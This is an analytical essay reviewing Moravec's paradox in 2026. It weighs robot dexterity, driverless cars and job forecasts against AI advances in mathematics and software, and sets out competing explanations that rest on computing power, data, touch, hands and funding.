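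Leet and colleagues calculate that performance doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. That rate can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once, and four months is a short period for fitting a trend. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the trials from video, including its own. But over the same months the fastest rate of completing steps rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost per step fell to less than a sixth, so the scoring doesn't account for all of the improvement.

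The paper's title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. If the same happens in robotics, progress in language models will carry over to robots, and the gap between the two could shrink faster than the field's history suggests.

### An unfamiliar home

None of these tests involved a robot working alone in a home it had never seen. Physical Intelligence tried something closer in April 2025. Its *π0.5* (2025) called adapting to new places and objects the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. According to TBPN's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), the company's robot succeeded at 50% to 80% of tasks such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen. The company wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before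 selling to consumers and described a 15-year timeline as realistic.

Small differences in reliability add up over a day. A robot that succeeds at each chore 96% of the time and has ten chores a day finishes all of them on only about two days in three. At 99%, it does so on about nine days in ten. The laundry robot Memo reached 99% in homes it didn't know, but only for a single chore. Physical Intelligence reports that another robot packed real customer orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, but it stayed at one workstation.

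By this standard, the language models' horizons also look shorter. If METR's curve keeps its usual slope, a model that succeeds half the time at 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time at tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure extrapolates well beyond what the data can support, but it shows that people judge robots by a stricter test. The test is stricter because a household can't undo a robot's mistakes, such as broken plates, the way a mathematician can discard failed proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts.

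Videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, with cuts that hide how slow it was. He suggests asking which abilities a demonstration leaves out. For example, a robot that folds shirts on a clear table hasn't shown that it can find the shirts, or change its plan if a child runs into the room.

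Newman also thinks hands are part of the problem. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But he finds no hand that combines this movement and touch with human strength and durability, and better software won't stop sensors from wearing out.

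### Cars without drivers

Waymo's driverless cars are the hardest case for the paradox to explain, because driving in traffic takes perception and movement, and by November 2026 the cars were giving the public more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

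Driverless cars came before the breakthroughs in mathematics. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, five years before AxiomProver solved the Putnam exam. The work was slow, since Google had started the project in 2009, but chess programs took decades.

METR's comparison across domains at first seems to support the paradox. In 2025 it estimated that time horizons in software, science questions and competition mathematics were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold.

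For Tesla, METR used reports of how far the cars travelled before the driver took over, and converted the distances into times. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, with an average of k hours between them, the chance of driving t hours without one is e^(−t/k). The car's time horizon is the value of t at which that chance is one half, which is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

The comparison leaves out Waymo because the company doesn't publish the data METR needed. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though it is unclear how to interpret the claim. Even 1,000 miles, at METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles an hour, would give a horizon of about 23 hours. Taken literally, that would put the driving software of 2017 nearly level with the best language models of November 2026, but the two horizons aren't equivalent, because a long drive repeats the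 same skills, while each step of a long software project depends on the steps before it. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress within a field, but they can't show whether driving is harder than programming.

The same comparison showed a gap much like Moravec's among tasks done on a computer. Models had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a screen by mouse and keyboard than on software and reasoning tasks. In one set of tests, more than 75% of the failures researchers examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had written a correct plan.

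On this evidence, Moravec's predicted order holds for handling objects but not for driving. A defender of the paradox could reasonably reply that driving is an unusually simple kind of movement, because a driver controls little more than speed and direction and tries to avoid contact, whereas a robot hand has to touch things all the time. That explanation fits the failures with bottles and dustpans, but it narrows the original claim, since Moravec grouped seeing and moving about with handling objects and expected all of them to come late.

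Waymo hasn't fully solved driving, either. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The freeway incident looks more like a failure of common sense than of vision or steering, since most people would understand at once why patrol cars were blocking the road.

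### Moravec's timetable

In 1991 Moravec gave dates for four stages of robot development, and in 1998 he added a date for the hardware. Three of the five periods have not ended, so some scores are provisional.

| Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | General-purpose robots find and handle most objects, climb stairs, clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients | Robots do single jobs well, but none does this range of work | At least 16 years late |
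| 2010–2020 | Robots learn from reward and punishment, adapting to their owner's home | Laboratories had the method by 2019, but household robots did not | Method on time, product late |
| 2020–2030 | Robots rehearse tasks in simulation | Simulation is standard for walking and less useful for handling objects | On time for walking |
| 2030–2040 | Reasoning programs join robots that already have human perception and movement | Expert reasoning has arrived, dexterity has not | Reasoning early, robots undecided |
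| 2020s | Hardware to match a brain is cheap | A $2,000 graphics card reaches his figure | Correct |

The hardware forecast was the most accurate. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his estimate.

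Moravec's prediction was least accurate for the first stage. He thought such a robot would need a billion operations a second, and ordinary desktop computers reached that speed soon after 2000, but household robots in 2010 mostly vacuumed floors. No robot then could cook dinner from fresh ingredients in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that is still true in 2026.

The learning stage is harder to score. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of large pretrained networks in robots into phases. From 2018 to 2021, these networks helped robots recognise objects and follow instructions, while hand-engineered software still determined how they moved. In 2022 and 2023, networks began to produce the movements themselves, and the current phase of real-world deployment began in 2024. Moravec expected robots to keep learning after they were sold, so that one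 that kept banging its elbow would gradually switch to its other hand. Companies now do most of the training before a robot reaches the customer. He was right that teaching robots new tasks would be "very tedious", since each chore in the robot olympics required hours of data.

Moravec expected the ordinary AI industry to perfect reasoning separately, while roboticists worked on perception and movement. He wrote that reasoning programs should be "quite superhuman" by about 2031. The proofs of 2026 came five years before that, so he was slightly too cautious about reasoning. He was also much too hopeful about robots, and both errors make the gap between the two wider than he predicted. His forecast was therefore more accurate about the order of progress than about the dates.

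### Gardeners, receptionists and cooks

In 1994 Pinker used the paradox to make a forecast about jobs. He wrote that intelligent machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". Thirty-two years later, people still do all six jobs.

He was right that robots would not soon replace gardeners and cooks. A robot that sweeps up successfully half the time cannot do either job, and AI has even created some manual work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

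The forecast is weakest for receptionists. Much of their work is answering questions, which Pinker listed among the abilities that seem easy but are hard for machines, and language models now do it well. The closest employment figures are for call centres. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots. The fall is small, and the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Receptionists also greet visitors and sign for parcels, so they may keep their jobs longer than people who only answer the phone.

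The threat to analysts took three decades to appear, and so far it has appeared mainly among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Overall US unemployment was 4.0% in November. Pinker's division between desk work and physical work now looks sound, but he was wrong to count receptionists among the workers whose jobs were safe.

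## The dispute over causes and predictive value, up to 2026

Researchers and journalists chose which tasks to compare between robots and language models, and this weakens the comparisons. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that this selection produces the paradox and that the paradox has no predictive power. If he is right, the paradox needs little explanation from evolution or computing power.

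### One hundred imagined tasks

Narayanan writes that a proper test would rate a sample of all tasks by how hard each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers study a much narrower set. They aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and they mostly avoid tasks that look hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices or hit songs. That leaves tasks like playing soccer, which is easy for people but hard for machines, and tasks like searching the web, which machines do far better than people.

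An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each group:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | a = 25 | b = 25 |
| Hard for people | c = 25 | d = 25 |

The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With all 100 tasks, r = (625 − 625) / 2,500 = 0, so knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. If researchers count only the 50 mismatched tasks, r = −625 / 625 = −1, and the paradox appears to hold perfectly. If they also count five tasks from each matching group, r is still −0.67.

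An earlier post on the forum LessWrong made a similar argument but blamed memory, saying that people remember the surprising cases and forget the ones that turned out as expected. It concluded that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, not opposite.

Both versions work better against Pinker's slogan, that hard problems are easy and easy problems are hard, than against Moravec's original claim. Moravec compared two kinds of skill, and adding tic-tac-toe and share prices to the list doesn't change whether machines learned to prove theorems before washing dishes. The choice of examples for each kind can still affect his claim. Someone who picks chess to represent reasoning and dishwashing to represent movement will get a different answer from someone who picks legal argument and driving.

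One remedy is to choose the tasks before the results come in. The 2016 survey of AI researchers did this, and three of its four pairings of a physical task with a mathematical one matched the paradox, but few of its tasks involved a robot body. Benjie Holson published his 15 household challenges in September 2025, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. Robots from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company couldn't choose tasks that suited its robots, but Holson had deliberately chosen only things that people do easily and robots couldn't yet do. The tasks on his harder second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, are of the same kind and include taking out the trash, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt.

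A fixed list can also leave out whatever its writer didn't foresee. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives an example in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention question answering, programming or mathematics.

Fixed lists therefore stop people from choosing tasks after seeing the results, but people can still fill the lists with tasks they find interesting. Preventing this would take a random sample of tasks, perhaps from official descriptions of what workers in each occupation do. Without one, Narayanan's objection to the general slogan stands. The narrower claim, that machines got good at proofs before handling objects, doesn't depend on a correlation across all tasks.

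### Robots, lawyers and checkable answers

Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives "false comfort" about robots, because people assume that a hard problem can't be solved suddenly. Computer vision was a hard problem until a sudden advance in 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but needed graphics chips to make them work. His warning has held up well. After seeing the results of his challenge, Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, though he cautions that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

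His view of reasoning has held up less well. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and contrasted these fields with closed ones like chess, where the rules are complete. Research mathematics also has strict rules, but nobody can list in advance the ideas a proof will need. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

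But Narayanan also suggested that reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer automatically. A program can play millions of chess games and get a quick, accurate result for each, but it can't get that for millions of legal arguments. Proof checkers such as Lean provide such results for mathematics, and automatic tests provide them for much of programming. Models remain weaker at work that no program can score, as METR and Epoch AI found when they tried models on their own research tasks. Whether answers can be checked automatically therefore predicts the results of 2026 better than whether a field is open or closed, and it doesn't depend on how long ago a skill evolved.

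Narayanan included the NP-complete problems among the tasks that are hard for both people and machines. These are thousands of puzzles whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In one of them, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions. Trying every choice can take 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

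In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent can grow more slowly than n, though the number of steps may still be enormous for large problems. The P versus NP question, which asks whether some fixed power of n is always enough, remains open. Narayanan's example still holds, but the mathematical case for it is weaker than when he wrote.

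### Erdil's evolutionary account

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, agrees that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for machines, but he thinks evolution explains much of the mismatch. He argues that genes can specify the brain's layout and how it learns, but carry too little information to specify what it knows. At one byte per synapse, as in Moravec's memory estimate, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte.

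Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 chip. That adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. The largest AI models have used at least as much computing power in training, and far more data. Erdil concludes that where people are still better, their brains must have better learning methods.

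Evolution should have refined those methods most for skills that are both old and important for survival. The second condition corrects Moravec's argument. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species can't, so there was little pressure to get better at it.

Erdil also proposes a way to recognise a refined skill without knowing its history. Natural selection leaves little variation in the skills it has refined most, so the best performers aren't far ahead of the average person. In mathematical research, by contrast, the best people may be ten times as productive as their colleagues. He therefore expects machines to first take over the tasks with the widest gap between the best people and the average after equal training.

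He expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels, composing music, digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Working in person doesn't in itself protect a job, because some in-person workers, such as teachers and pharmacists, don't need unusual dexterity.

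Two years later, the forecast looks good for mathematics and software, and no robot can do a plumber's job. It is harder to say how much evolution explains these results, because Erdil's rule also depends on the amount of training data, and he doesn't say how to weigh the two. Recognising faces is an ancient and important skill, but machines learned it early because they had millions of labelled photographs. If they had learned it late, the rule would have explained that too, by evolution instead of data.

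### Did computers have to catch up with the brain?

Moravec's explanation was that old skills need a lot of computing power, so his hardware forecast is worth checking more closely. His first target was even lower than the one in *Mind Children*. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he put the brain at one trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years. His final target was 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

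Moravec was about right on price too. His forecast was for a $1,000 machine, and $1,000 in 1997 bought about as much as $2,000 in 2025, when a $1,999 graphics card reached his figure for computing power. The rest of the computer costs extra, but his deadline was still five years away. Earlier progress was also close to his curve. Grace (2015) found that a given amount of computing cost about three times what his 1997 graph implied, a small error for a forecast that prices would fall by a factor of thousands over 18 years.

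Moravec correctly forecast when chips would reach 100 million MIPS, but nobody knows whether that speed is enough to match a brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times as much. Moravec replied that the useful result matters, not the number of signals. Erdil's range includes both figures.

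Walking is a better test of his explanation, because robots can now do it. A common type of walking policy for a four-legged robot takes in about 235 numbers, passes them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and sets 12 joints. Multiplying the sizes of neighbouring layers and adding the results gives about 286,000 weights. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the language models in the Turing test, has 405 billion, about 1.4 million times as many. Using each weight takes about two operations, and such a policy typically runs 50 times a second:

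286,000 weights × 2 operations × 50 times a second ≈ 29 million operations a second, or roughly 29 MIPS.

Moravec put the computing power available to AI and robotics programs at 30 MIPS by 1994. A robot of that time could have run a modern walking policy, but training one would have taken too long. Rudin and colleagues needed four minutes to train a robot to walk on flat ground. In that time, a graphics card that performs 40 trillion operations a second can do about 10¹⁶ operations, which would take a 30-MIPS computer about ten years. A lack of computing power did hold walking back, but because it made learning too slow, not because a walking robot needs computing power close to a brain's.

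Handling objects may need larger networks than language does. The robotics company Generalist reports in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) that its models with one billion weights stopped improving as it added more training data, while models with six or seven billion continued to improve. Other researchers had seen language models stall in this way at around ten million weights. Generalist sees the difference as an echo of Moravec's paradox. The difference is some evidence that dexterity needs larger networks, but the comparison is across different data and designs. Seven billion weights is also still small by the standards of language models, and today's chips can easily run a network of that size.

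### Terabytes of knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the same 1998 commentary. Moravec had argued that AI improves at the pace of its hardware, citing examples that included chess, image analysis and speech recognition. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computers were too slow for them. They worked instead in fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason for those fields to advance as fast as hardware.

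Moravec answered that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes. When Hanson pressed him, he still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI", but he also gave an example in which it wasn't enough. If 1,000 researchers had ordinary computers that doubled in power every year, they would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with machines a hundred times as powerful would have the necessary hardware in year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error in time. He conceded that larger systems would need much more data gathering, and hoped that a growing robot industry would pay for it.

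Hanson's distinction fits what happened next. Language models had a ready supply of knowledge in the large amount of writing people had already put online, but robots had no such supply. The largest language models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, or short pieces of text, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Fifteen trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would take about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping, which roughly supports his estimate. The largest set of robot data he knew of covered about one year. People produced it by repeatedly steering robots through the same task by remote control, while computers recorded the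 video and the position of every motor.

Goldberg considers two substitutes, simulation and YouTube videos. Simulation suits walking much better than handling objects. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single walking policy on about 1,000 simulated robot designs, and it also worked on real robots. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Goldberg therefore recommends using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data. Sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. Waymo's cars also collect data as they work. This helps to explain why automated driving, which the paradox predicted poorly, came so much earlier than automated housework.

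The gap is already much smaller than 100,000 to one. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the company had half a million hours (about 57 years) of data by April 2026, mostly from devices that people wore while working with their hands. After about an hour of further training on robot data for each task, its new model averaged 99% success on a few simple jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model averaged 64%, and a model without the earlier training averaged 19%. The new model also had better algorithms and more computing power, so data can't explain all of the improvement.

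An earlier Generalist experiment isolates the data better. The company trained copies of a model on different amounts of data and then gave them all the same further training. Their errors followed a power law:

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data divides the error by 2^α. More data helped on all 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing food.

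How much data is enough remains a guess. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot thinks that a robot able to do common chores straight out of the box may require 100 million hours of data, 董 reported in *机器人"ChatGPT时刻"最快两年* in July 2026. That is 200 times what Generalist had in April, and collecting it at the company's late-2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week would take almost two centuries. Either collection would have to speed up enormously or robots would have to learn from less data. Robots are beginning to learn from less. Generalist's GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*.

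### A match and a numb fingertip

Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that learning from data worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them for people. Speech software, for example, uses methods that telephone companies developed to fit more calls onto a wire while keeping the words intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

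Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots trained on video alone won't become dexterous, and that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

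He cited Holson's challenges as examples of what robots couldn't do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. Holson, who works with Brooks, had expected both tasks to require them. Holson explains that a camera on the wrist can show how far the rubber fingers bend or how much a knife squashes the bread, and the model can infer the force from that.

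These robots failed about half the time, so touch might still make them more reliable. The match experiment is consistent with this, since the woman did eventually light the match. Brooks has a stronger point about hands, on which he and Newman agree. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or a suction cup, as they did decades ago.

### Money and slow experiments

Robotics also had less money. Moravec told Hanson that AI laboratories could never have afforded a supercomputer, even by pooling decades of funding. In 1992 he tried his mapping program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors and got about 40 MIPS, no more than two ordinary workstations would have provided.

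Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that robot builders have to pay people to produce data. A language model can fail a million times overnight without breaking anything, but physical experiments are slow, and Yao notes that a single failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot.

Brooks says large technology companies are now spending tens of billions of dollars on humanoid robots. Start-ups are raising large sums too. Voss (2026), in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*, reports that Genesis AI, which pairs human-sized robot hands with a glove for recording data, raised $500 million in November at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Lack of money can explain some of the delay, but investors also stayed away because robots were hard to build, and OpenAI had plenty of money when it closed its robotics team.

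### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, because money buys both data and chips, but experiments that change one thing at a time could separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Train larger models on the same data, for the same robot | Performance stays the same |
| Data | Give the same model many more recorded movements | Errors stop falling while robots are still clumsy |
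| Touch | Train two identical robots, one with touch sensors | Both become equally reliable |
| Hands | Let a skilled person operate the robot remotely | The person does the job quickly and reliably |
| Money | Keep funding high for a decade | Progress is no faster than before |

Robot companies already run a version of the test for hands whenever they record training data. A person completes the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, usually with little or no sense of touch. For those tasks, the grippers and cameras are evidently good enough, so when the robot fails without an operator, the cause is its software. The test is less informative about speed, because remote operators are slow, and about tasks that nobody can do with such grippers.

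A language model that could handle objects well without any robot data would be evidence against the data explanation. The models that operated a real two-armed robot in 2026 scored up to 48%, which is too low to settle the question. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that robot laboratories mostly train their own models on their own data, so advances in language models have so far had only a weak effect on robots.

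Evolution is the hardest explanation to test because it also predicts that machines will need a lot of data. The explanations differ in how much data they predict. If evolution gave people much better learning methods for movement than for language, machines should need more experience to match human hands than the 100,000 years of reading and viewing behind a large language model. If Yao's 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years, turned out to be enough for robots to learn everyday dexterity, physical skill would have needed less data than language, and the long delay would have come mainly from the lack of recordings.
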